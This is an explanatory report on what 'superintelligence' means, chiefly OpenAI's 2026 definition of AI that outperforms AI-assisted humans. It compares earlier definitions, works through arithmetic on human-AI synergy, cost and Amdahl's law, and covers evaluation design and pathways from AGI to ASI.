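# Whether AI will surpass people who are themselves assisted by AI, and what "superintelligence" means in debates about the economy

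## What superintelligence means and which humans it is measured against

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical kind of AI that is far more capable than humans across nearly all mental work. Writers disagree about whether it must outdo an ordinary person or the best one alive, one person or a large team, and people with pen and paper or people with every tool they own. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas for the economy published on April 6, 2026, is unusually demanding about tools. It defines superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when" those humans have AI to help them, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports. This report calls that the assisted-human definition.

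Without the last clause, a machine could qualify even if people using it still did better than the machine alone. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, but a mathematician with a calculator multiplies just as fast and can also set up the problem. Similarly, if an AI system writes better legal briefs than any unaided lawyer, a firm still has a reason to employ lawyers as long as a lawyer using the system writes better briefs than the system alone. Once AI meets the assisted-human definition, that reason is gone, at least as far as the quality of the brief is concerned, which is why the clause matters so much to arguments about wages and taxes.

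Some of the first press coverage left out the comparison with AI-assisted humans. Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that OpenAI meant the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described software that does not yet exist and can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks. This shorter wording sets a much lower bar. Five months earlier, OpenAI had already written in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) of systems that beat the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions, while admitting that they were uneven and had serious weaknesses. Such a win counts towards meeting Goldman's version, but counts for little under the assisted-human definition if the human contestants had no AI.

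The same doubt applies to OpenAI's statement that the transition is under way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's evidence is that leading systems have moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them hours, with projects of several months to follow if progress continues. Task length shows how AI is gaining on people, but not how quickly or how well a person using the same AI would finish the same project.

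### Models, agents and what they can do

A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data, mostly text, to produce outputs such as answers or code. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that "effective compute" grows tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, then rounds the product down.

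Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks, but here too definitions differ on which human. Genewein and colleagues use the median person. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". That standard is much harder to meet, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) matches it to a level at which AI equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

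The strongest systems of late 2026 outperform most experts at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that AI produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. They credit one of these to Claude, a model made by Anthropic. They also report that AI proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, and that it found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Their list also includes the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which they credit to a human programmer, Jarred Sumner, who used AI to do it. AI's abilities remain uneven, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*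 (2026) describes models as strong in writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poor at long-term memory.

Falling prices will spread these abilities. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This makes AI cheaper to use on its own and also makes the same AI available to the people it competes with.

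### From Good's clever man to OpenAI's assisted one

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest definition still in wide use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In another passage, which the quotation archive organism.earth reproduces, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. On that view, a clever man with a computer ought to outperform a clever man without one. Good's definition doesn't mention a computer, so most readers would assume it refers to the man without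 one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

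Bostrom, like Good, compared the machine with individual people, and this leaves a gap in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom noted that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers to produce. A machine that is cleverer than each of them is not necessarily better at chip design than all 400 working together with their design software. It might be if it ran as hundreds of copies, and Genewein and colleagues list exact copying among the advantages of digital intelligence. But this adds a premise that is not in Good's definition.

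Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence would consist of. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) allowed that it might run on "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry". A person joined closely enough to a machine would then be the superintelligence. OpenAI instead treats the person assisted by AI as the standard a superintelligence must surpass. Neither text specifies how close the connection must be before a tool becomes part of its user's mind.

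In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The 1998 definition had used the "best human brains" as the comparison rather than "humans", though "greatly" probably makes up most of the difference. The book also separates three forms, which *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarises: speed superintelligence works like a faster human, collective superintelligence works like a group of humans, and quality superintelligence does what humans cannot. This account describes the machine in some detail, but it describes the humans in less detail and their tools not at all.

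Morris and colleagues make the comparison more exact by grading AI in percentiles against a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. For a writing task, for example, the sample includes only literate people. "Competent" AI reaches the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" AI "outperforms 100% of humans", and a system that does so over a wide range of non-physical tasks is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies as superhuman at that one task only. Because percentiles rank individuals, the scale doesn't cover teams, and AI that beats the best person qualifies as superhuman regardless of the margin.

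Morris and colleagues call it an open question whether a test should let the human competitors use tools, "including potentially AI-powered tools", and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. Comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be of little use to a regulator, because the realistic alternative is a driver whose car already has some. The assisted-human definition, which OpenAI published two and a half years later, rests on the same reasoning, but Morris and colleagues applied that reasoning to the design of tests and did not change their top level.

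Other writers compare superintelligence with larger numbers of people. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) requires AI to be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or to play perfectly where perfection is possible, as in noughts and crosses. No person or group of people should be able to improve on the AI's estimates. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes intellectual feats beyond any person or even any collection of people. Genewein and colleagues use a comparison group of tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010.

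Only *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the margin into a formula. For each family of tasks, it subtracts the average quality of a team of experts (or of the best existing automated system) from the AI's average quality, then divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. A result of 2 or more, roughly 95% confidence, counts as superhuman. Both sides work under the same limits on infrastructure and price. A weakness of the rule is that the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so even a very small lead will count as superhuman in a long enough test.

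| Definition | Which humans | How many | With what tools | On what tasks | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any man, however clever | One | Not stated | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | One | Not stated | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Not stated | Not stated | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
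| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All humans | Individuals and groups | Not stated | Every cognitive domain | Significant, or perfect play |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | All humans | One | Left open | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2023 | All humans | Individuals and groups | Not stated | Intellectual feats | Beyond what they can do at all |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | Vetted experts | Teams | Same infrastructure and price limits as the AI | Every family in a set of tests | About two standard errors |
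| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026 | Human beings | Not stated | Not stated | Virtually all domains | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Experts | Tens of thousands | Technology of 2010 | Virtually all tasks | A clear step above, in a tenth of the time |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | The smartest | Not stated | AI, without saying which | Not stated | Not stated |

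OpenAI's entry is strict about tools but vague about nearly everything else, which could soon matter in practice. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. If "people" means people using AI, every better assistant raises human ability and makes room for a higher limit. If it means people without AI, human ability grows slowly and gives little reason to raise the limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure, but perplexity scores how well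 a model predicts text and doesn't by itself compare the model with people.

### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion goes away when writers specify both sides of each comparison between AI and people. AI alone means a system doing a task with no human involved after the instruction. An unaided person does the task without AI, and an assisted person does it with AI available. Comparing AI alone with an unaided person shows which is better at the task, and Good's and Bostrom's definitions are most naturally read as being about this comparison. OpenAI's test compares AI alone with an assisted person, which shows whether the person still adds anything. An employer deciding whether to buy AI for the staff needs to compare an assisted person with the same person unaided.

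The gain in that last comparison is augmentation. Synergy is harder to achieve: it is the gain of a person with AI over the better of the person alone and the AI alone. If H is the person's score alone, A the AI's score alone and T their score together, then

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − (the larger of H and A)

Suppose a reviewer looks for errors in 100 contracts, each of which contains one. She finds 60 alone, the AI finds 80 alone, and she finds 74 using the AI. Augmentation is 14, a large improvement on her working alone. Synergy is −6, because the AI alone finds six more errors than the two together. She could have found 80 by accepting every answer the AI gave, so on balance her own judgement made her miss six more errors. The same results allow a company selling the AI as an assistant to quote the 14 and someone predicting the end of contract reviewers to quote the 6.

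Now suppose that she learns which of the AI's answers to distrust, and the two together find 86. Augmentation rises to 26 and synergy to +6. The AI still beats the unaided reviewer by 20, but it loses to the assisted one. Whenever AI alone is better than the unaided person, it beats the assisted person exactly when synergy is negative. If the unaided person was better than the AI, negative synergy means only that the person did worse with the AI's help. These comparisons also assume that the AI helping her is the same system as the AI working alone. With last year's model she might find only 70, and the AI alone would be ahead again even though her skill had not changed.

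## What it would take for AI to beat people who are using AI

Taken literally, the assisted-human definition may set a test that no AI can pass. A lawyer with access to the same AI she is competing against can submit its brief unchanged, and hers will be just as good. If she fixes even one mistake, hers will be better. So if both sides have the same system and only quality counts, a person who uses it sensibly can always at least tie, however capable AI becomes.

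Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, pointed out in 2026 that a chess team of a person and a computer can draw against a computer if the person defers to the machine on every move. The person is then "pure deadweight". Computers alone easily win more games per dollar than such teams, because someone has to pay the person.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI can be compared with people who use AI. Another approach is to identify which assumption behind the tie could fail. The lawyer loses if her assistant is weaker than the AI she competes with, if her changes make the assistant's answers worse, if she takes too long or costs too much, or if she cannot judge the assistant's work. OpenAI's wording could refer to any of these four quite different events.

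### Four readings of the definition

AI can most easily beat people who are using an older or cheaper model. Suppose a developer keeps its newest model in-house for six months, and during that time the model writes better briefs than any lawyer using last year's version. AI has then outperformed assisted lawyers, but only until the lawyers get the new model. The same model can also perform better for one user than for another. Genewein and colleagues note that extra computing at the time of use, for example to generate many answers and select one, can take a model beyond the limits of its training. A lawyer with a monthly subscription therefore has a weaker assistant than a company that runs a thousand copies overnight. If superintelligence means outperforming people who are assisted by AI, whether it exists depends partly on which models those people can use and how much computing they have.

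AI also beats people who use it if they make its answers worse. The contract reviewer in the previous section found 74 errors with an AI that found 80 alone. An employer would notice that quality rises when staff stop editing the AI's answers. If staff were told to leave the answers alone, they would tie with the AI again, so this way of beating them depends on how people behave, not on the most they could achieve.

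Few professionals would agree to accept everything, though. It also isn't safe to use the more attractive rule of overriding the AI only when you are more confident than it is. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the cases either one rates as 80% likely, 80% turn out to be true. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into an answer will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule amounts to always following the same one. Such a rule can safely switch to the other only when the other is completely certain, and 95% sure is not enough.

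An invented example shows how this can happen. A radiologist and an AI look for fractures in the same 100 X-rays:

- On 40 X-rays, both are 80% sure that there is a fracture, and there always is.
- On another 40, both are 60% sure that there is no fracture, and they are right about 20.
- On the last 20, they disagree. One is 80% sure of a fracture and the other is 60% sure that there is none. Each is the confident one ten times, and the less confident one is always right.

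Alone, each gets 70 right. Each is also calibrated, with 40 of 50 answers correct at 80% confidence and 30 of 50 at 60%. But if they follow whoever is more confident, they get only 60 right.

The radiologist could fix this by learning from past cases that the doubtful one is usually right when the two disagree. Peng and colleagues identify such knowledge as one of two conditions that make combined predictions work. The other is that the predictions are independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. Their theorem, which covers only yes-or-no questions, shows that someone who tries to improve on the AI gives up the guarantee of matching it. It doesn't show that people make AI worse on average, although the paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which most studies found no synergy.

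Cost gives AI a more lasting advantage. Suppose an AI working alone takes 6 minutes to attempt a task and succeeds 80% of the time. If a person then spends two hours reviewing and correcting the result, the success rate rises to 90%. In the last row of the table, a cheap automatic check looks for failures, and the AI retries once if the check finds one.

| | Success rate | Average time per task | Successes per hour |
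|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 6 minutes | 8 |
| AI with human review | 90% | 2 hours 6 minutes | About 0.43 |
| AI alone, with a check and one retry | 96% | About 7 minutes | 8 |

The AI and its reviewer together succeed on 90% of attempts, compared with 80% for the AI alone, but the AI alone produces 8 successes an hour and the pair only about 0.43. A company that files one lawsuit cares about the success rate, while a company that answers thousands of routine complaints cares more about the hourly figure. Reviewing ten tasks takes the reviewer 20 hours and adds one success. At $100 an hour, each extra success costs $2,000, which might be cheap for a merger agreement and too expensive for a parking appeal.

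The retry makes the reviewer's position much worse. The calculation assumes that the AI's second attempt fails independently of the first, which is optimistic, because the same error in interpreting a task may recur. But if the assumption holds, the AI alone beats the original pair on both measures. The reviewer can use the check and the retry too, but then only 4% of the tasks contain mistakes for her to find. If she still catches half of the failures, she adds one success for every 50 tasks, at a cost of $10,000. She is as skilled as before, and the pair still has the higher success rate, but fewer and fewer employers will find the difference worth paying for.

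The remaining possibility is that the AI's work becomes too long or too difficult for people to check. For example, an engineer might have to approve or reject 3,000-page designs for power stations. If she approves them all, she does as well as the AI, but she can't tell whether that is wise. If she tries to be selective, she will reject some good designs and approve some bad ones, and she may do worse than if she had approved them all. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility of very large groups of AI agents that produce far more than people could read in full, and list how people could steer such groups as an open research question.

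AI will probably undercut people using AI on cost before people lose the ability to judge its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts especially strong results on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on tasks of this kind that would take people years or even decades. A person can judge such work by running the tests, even without reading the code, so AI's advantage there is speed and price. AI is likely to improve more slowly on work that is hard to check, and it is also harder to tell whether AI has overtaken anyone at that work.

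### Fixing people's tools at 2010

Genewein and colleagues avoid the tie by comparing AI with people who don't have modern AI. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the median person, and ASI as AI that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for ASI to exceed is the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size.

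Genewein and colleagues then point out that human performance is a moving target, because people become more capable as their technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and using it to do the task, which is the lawyer's trick on a larger scale. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by requiring an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning of 2010. The experts could not build an ASI with 2010 technology. The ASI must also be faster than the experts, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

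With 30,000 experts, the AI would have to do better than 300,000 years of combined work within a year. This is a very high bar, but clearing it wouldn't show that AI outperforms people who use AI, because a team using that same AI might still get better results than the AI alone. And in most offices, people could have nothing to add to the work of an AI that fell far short of the bar, since few jobs require ten years of work by an entire research field. The 2010 baseline gives superintelligence a stable meaning, which is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't settle the question that OpenAI's definition raises.

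Genewein and colleagues also describe an alternative that comes closer. On their "human obsolescence" definition, an ASI is a system that performs virtually identically whether it works alone or with a large group of people, so T − A, in the previous section's notation, is about zero. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's wording. If people use the AI as well as they possibly can, T never falls below A, so the AI can never outperform them, but the gap between T and A can still shrink to zero.

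They expect this bar to be higher than the 2010 one, perhaps much higher, because people might continue to amplify their abilities with AI long after it has overtaken groups of experts. They set the definition aside because it invites what they consider a common oversight. Even if people could no longer add any cognitive work to an ASI, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete. This seems to be an objection to the name more than to the test. When a town's residents choose a bridge rather than a tunnel, they don't improve the engineering, so a test of engineering could find that people add nothing even though their choice determines what gets built.

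Planned Obsolescence proposes a scale for the same idea, based on how a sector's output would change if everyone in it stopped working. Today, output would fall by 100% in every major sector, because machines such as tractors still need people to operate them. AI reaches "adequacy" when output would fall by less than 100%, and "parity" when losing the people would reduce output less than losing the AI. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. Human obsolescence would come just before supremacy, when removing people would leave output unchanged. Removing people can raise output on this scale only because it measures productivity, which accounts for the time and money spent on them.

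Fixing people's tools at 2010 can also be criticized as unfair. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) observes that researchers designed many tests for models without tools, whereas current models run code and search the web. Krakauer argues that testing such a model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. People in the comparison should keep their tools too, since most of what distinguishes human thinking depends on inventions such as writing and mathematics. Krakauer also offers statistical evidence that AI abilities became less uniform during 2024, partly because of tools. On five benchmarks, the share of variation between models explained by a single general factor fell from 92% to 77%. This evidence is weak because each figure is based on only seven models, but the argument about fairness doesn't depend on it.

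Krakauer adds that the tools now include language models. If people may use their normal tools, they will eventually have the AI they are competing against, and the lawyer can tie again. Genewein and colleagues have a good reason to resist this, because a standard that rises with every new model is a poor way to measure progress. But Krakauer's rule is better for questions about jobs, because an employer in 2026 is comparing AI with people who use current technology, not the technology of 2010.

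### Designing a fair test

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that AI researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. They want researchers to test teams of people and AI as well. Many official capability thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison have access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

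A test of the assisted-human definition should compare experts alone, AI alone and experts with AI on the same tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which is about the risk that AI helps people do harm, recommends that developers publish all three scores with confidence intervals. The experts must use the same version of the model that is tested alone, because otherwise the test may only show which model is better.

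The AI alone and the human-AI pair also need the same time limit and the same total budget. If the pair spends $200 on two hours of a lawyer's time, the AI alone should get an extra $200 of computing, which it could use for more attempts or longer reasoning. Since the winner may change with the budget, researchers should repeat the test at several levels. One reasonable criterion is that AI has surpassed assisted experts when, at every realistic budget, extra computing improves the results more than adding a person does.

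The experts need a fair chance too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that a poorly prepared human group can produce an artificially low baseline, and it suggests extra time, relevant tools and financial rewards. Training in how to use the AI is just as important. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan in which non-experts who used a language model as a sounding board produced work closer to expert quality, while experts who let the model do most of the writing produced worse work. After only a short practice session, experts might still use the model that way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and logging their time and tool use, partly because people in the group without AI can easily use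 it anyway.

The choice of tasks can decide the result in advance. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, deliberately uses tasks that neither people nor AI can do best alone. Each task must include something the best coding agents cannot do and enough repetitive or low-level work to make doing it by hand inefficient. This is a sensible way to study teamwork, but a win for people working with AI on these tasks does not show how common such tasks are. For a fair comparison, researchers could draw tasks at random from a profession's real work before anyone knows which side does better on them.

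Graders should not know who produced what. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes how this was done in a comparison of two AI systems. The researchers gave the transcripts random codes and removed formatting marks and information about length. They told the evaluators only that the study compared two conversational systems, and they excluded anyone who had recently published on AI in psychiatry. Participants are harder to blind because they know whether they are using AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) acknowledges this as a possible source of bias in its own trial of five participants.

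Such small trials cannot detect the differences that matter here. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. At that threshold, a simple comparison needs about 330 tasks on each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one. With two hours of review per task, that is roughly 660 hours of expert time for a single budget level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI models in place of people in early tests to save money, but not in a final assessment, because the models probably underrepresent human biases and tiredness, which could make an assisted person lose.

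Blind grading also depends on graders being able to recognise better work. If neither the experts nor the graders can follow an AI's design for a power station, a low score may only mean that the graders misunderstood it. Researchers would then have to wait for results, such as whether the station runs safely and at the promised cost, and several new generations of AI models could be released before then.

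## The case that AI will surpass people even when AI helps them

People who expect AI to surpass assisted humans argue mostly from the differences between computers and brains, which anyone can examine without running a trial. Sam Altman said in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would, at some point in its development, do "a better job being the CEO of a major company than any executive" (Angelo 2026, Fortune). Executives and their staff can already use AI, so if Altman meant executives as they actually work, he was describing AI that outperforms assisted people.

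Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people would benefit from faster computers too, but that "AIs will benefit disproportionately". On this view, a person and her AI both improve every year, but the AI improves more, so her part in the joint result shrinks until the delay and mistakes she introduces outweigh what she adds. The argument holds only if digital minds have advantages that a person can't acquire by using one.

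### What a person gains by using a digital mind

Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages, all of which grow with more or faster computers. A lawyer who uses AI benefits from each of them to some extent.

Language models can take in several books within seconds. For most purposes, a lawyer who has one search 10,000 pages of evidence is as well off as if she could read that fast herself. She is worse off when she has to check a passage in context, because she still reads at a few hundred words a minute. Her slowness may have benefits, though. Genewein and colleagues mention Neil Lawrence's argument that people form compact, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that machines without this limit might never need such models. If so, the lawyer contributes something the AI lacks. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human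 writing seems to give language models at least some human abstractions.

More compute also speeds up the reasoning between input and output, either by running one line of thought faster or by running many at once. The lawyer can benefit from both when she delegates the reasoning to an AI, but not on any step she insists on thinking through herself. Similarly, an AI may have enough working memory to compare one clause with every other clause in a huge contract, and she can ask it what it found. But if the answer depends on 400 clauses at once, she can't hold the reasons for it in her head.

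AI can also move to a faster computer, perhaps even while it is running. The lawyer gets nearly the full benefit of this change, since her assistant improves without any effort from her.

The AI's greatest advantage over the lawyer is that it can be copied exactly. A company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned on the job, run 1,000 copies for an afternoon and then switch them off. The lawyer can use 1,000 copies too, but she has to brief them and read their work by herself. In an eight-hour day, she can spend 48 minutes supervising each of ten copies, but only 29 seconds on each of 1,000. If the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute all went into running more copies of the same model, her time per copy would fall from eight hours to 29 seconds in three years.

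The last advantage is that copies of a model can share experience by exchanging recordings of what they have done, or even the changes that learning makes to the numbers inside the model. The lawyer has to put what she learns from a negotiation into words before anyone else can use it. She still has some protection because, as Genewein and colleagues warn, records of other people's decisions don't always contain enough information to learn how to make such decisions.

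A person who uses AI therefore benefits from what all six advantages produce, but acquires hardly any of them herself. This need not matter for a single answer, since she can submit the AI's answer as her own. She falls behind the AI when the work requires her to read, think, remember or supervise, and the more of this the work requires, the further behind she falls.

### The person as the slow step

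Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours. AI takes over 95% of the work and does it 100 times faster, in 57 minutes. The person keeps the other five hours. The project now takes 5 hours and 57 minutes, which is about 17 times faster than before, while an AI that did everything at that speed would need one hour. In general, if people keep a share p of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, then

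speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It implies that faster AI soon stops helping the pair:

| Share of the work people keep | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

If people do 5% of the work, making the AI ten times faster raises the total speed-up only from 17 times to 20 times. Giving the AI most of that remaining work raises it far more, so the incentive to remove people grows as AI gets faster. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make AI more autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive.

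But the table compares speeds, and the comparison is fair only if the AI does the last 5% at least as well as the person did. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025, Altman expected "figuring out what questions to ask" to matter more than finding the answers. If people keep that part of the work and do it better than AI, then AI working alone may spend its hour answering the wrong question.

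In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. He replies to arguments from bottlenecks that if some human task still holds everything up, AGI in this sense hasn't arrived. That is correct, but it changes the objection from what AI can achieve to when it will achieve it, and automating the last 5% of tasks could take one year or fifty.

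Slow experiments, a common objection to forecasts of very fast progress, also make it easier for a person assisted by AI to keep up with AI alone. Suppose a project takes AI one hour alone or six hours with a person, plus 1,000 hours of waiting for cells to grow. The totals are 1,001 and 1,006 hours, so involving the person adds only about half a percent. Better AI might need fewer experiments because it chooses them better, but a person using that AI could run the same ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and particle physics and drug development less. If people become dispensable because they are slow, this will probably happen first in fields where research involves little waiting.

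MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply the argument to politics. If technology advanced ten times faster while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think AI advisers could help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. They conclude that people should prepare for such decisions now, so they assume that people will still be making them.

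### The "no human ceiling" assumption

This case depends largely on AI continuing to improve past about the human level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plans. The first is that there is "no human ceiling". Under current methods, broadly interpreted, they do not see "any fundamental blockers that limit AI systems to human-level capabilities", so they treat more powerful AI as a serious possibility.

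They give two reasons in a footnote. First, merely automating what people can already do, and running it at much larger scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people accomplish. Second, AI can work directly with kinds of information that people don't natively understand. Their example is AlphaFold, whose grasp of proteins they say far exceeds any human's.

Both grounds support the claim that AI can surpass unaided people, and AlphaFold already has at its one task, predicting protein structures. They give weaker support to the claim that AI can surpass assisted people. A biologist can use AlphaFold's predictions without being able to make them herself, just as a pilot can use radar without being able to sense radio waves. She loses this benefit only if she has to understand the predictions herself at each step, for example because she wants to approve every change to a new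 drug.

Shah and colleagues argue that supervising AI becomes harder as it surpasses its supervisors, and they propose using AI to help with the supervision. Their plan can work only if people with AI can judge systems that people without it cannot. The plan covers only AI at the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

### Four pathways from AGI to superintelligence

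Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could go from matching a typical person to surpassing large groups of experts. AI could progress in all four ways at once.

Developers could keep scaling up compute, models and data. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would be 10 billion times greater after a decade, enough to run more copies of each AI running today than there are people. Each copy would be no more intelligent, but millions of fast human-level systems might together be superintelligent.

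MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. They estimate that this effort grows at least 25-fold a year, while research effort as a whole grows less than 5%. At these rates, if AI and human effort started out equal, AI would account for 96% of the total after one year and 99.8% after two. This calculation assumes that AI and human researchers are interchangeable. If people still did something that AI could not, the remaining 0.2% could limit how fast research as a whole advanced.

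The growth must also slow eventually. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before reaching limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. But even in their moderate scenario, AI research effort grows about twelvefold a year.

A second pathway is a new kind of algorithm. Current models do not keep learning reliably after training, and a method that fixed this could matter more than another tenfold increase in compute. Nobody can confidently forecast such a discovery.

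AI systems could also form groups, such as fully automated companies, that are more capable than any member. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would remove the need for layers of managers. They leave open how much copies of the same model would gain by working together, since human teams benefit from having members with different skills. Ability can also matter more than numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves.

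The most dramatic path is recursive improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. AI could do this by writing better code and designs, producing better training data, or dividing work among specialists and using the resources saved to specialise further.

The main objection to recursive improvement is diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. They reply that developers could increase the number of AI systems doing research 18-fold in a little over a year at current growth rates. They acknowledge that this answers the objection only for the thinking part of research, because these systems must still run experiments and wait for the results.

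MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress can sustain itself without more hardware only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. Otherwise, the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which then improves its successor by only 1.5 times, and the process fizzles out. Office photocopiers, introduced in 1959, presumably sped up research into better photocopiers without causing runaway progress. Based on past efficiency gains in software, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI would meet the condition.

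These pathways affect people who use AI in different ways. Scaling and new algorithms also give them better assistants. The third pathway, groups of AI, leaves people further behind because groups are harder to supervise than single systems. With recursive improvement, people fall further behind during any delay in getting the newest model. If a developer keeps each model to itself for six months, the public's best model has about a third of the effective compute of the developer's when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a tenth when it grows a hundredfold.

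Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow AI down, and possible ways around them. The last column of the table, which is not part of their analysis, covers how each friction would affect people assisted by AI.

| Friction | How it could slow AI | What could offset it | Effect on assisted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data runs short | Simulations and AI-generated data | They keep an edge where experience is unwritten |
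| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI and greater efficiency | Their judgement is worth more if it saves expensive computing |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods stop short of AGI | New methods | They keep whatever the networks cannot do |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI researchers | They have longer to adapt |
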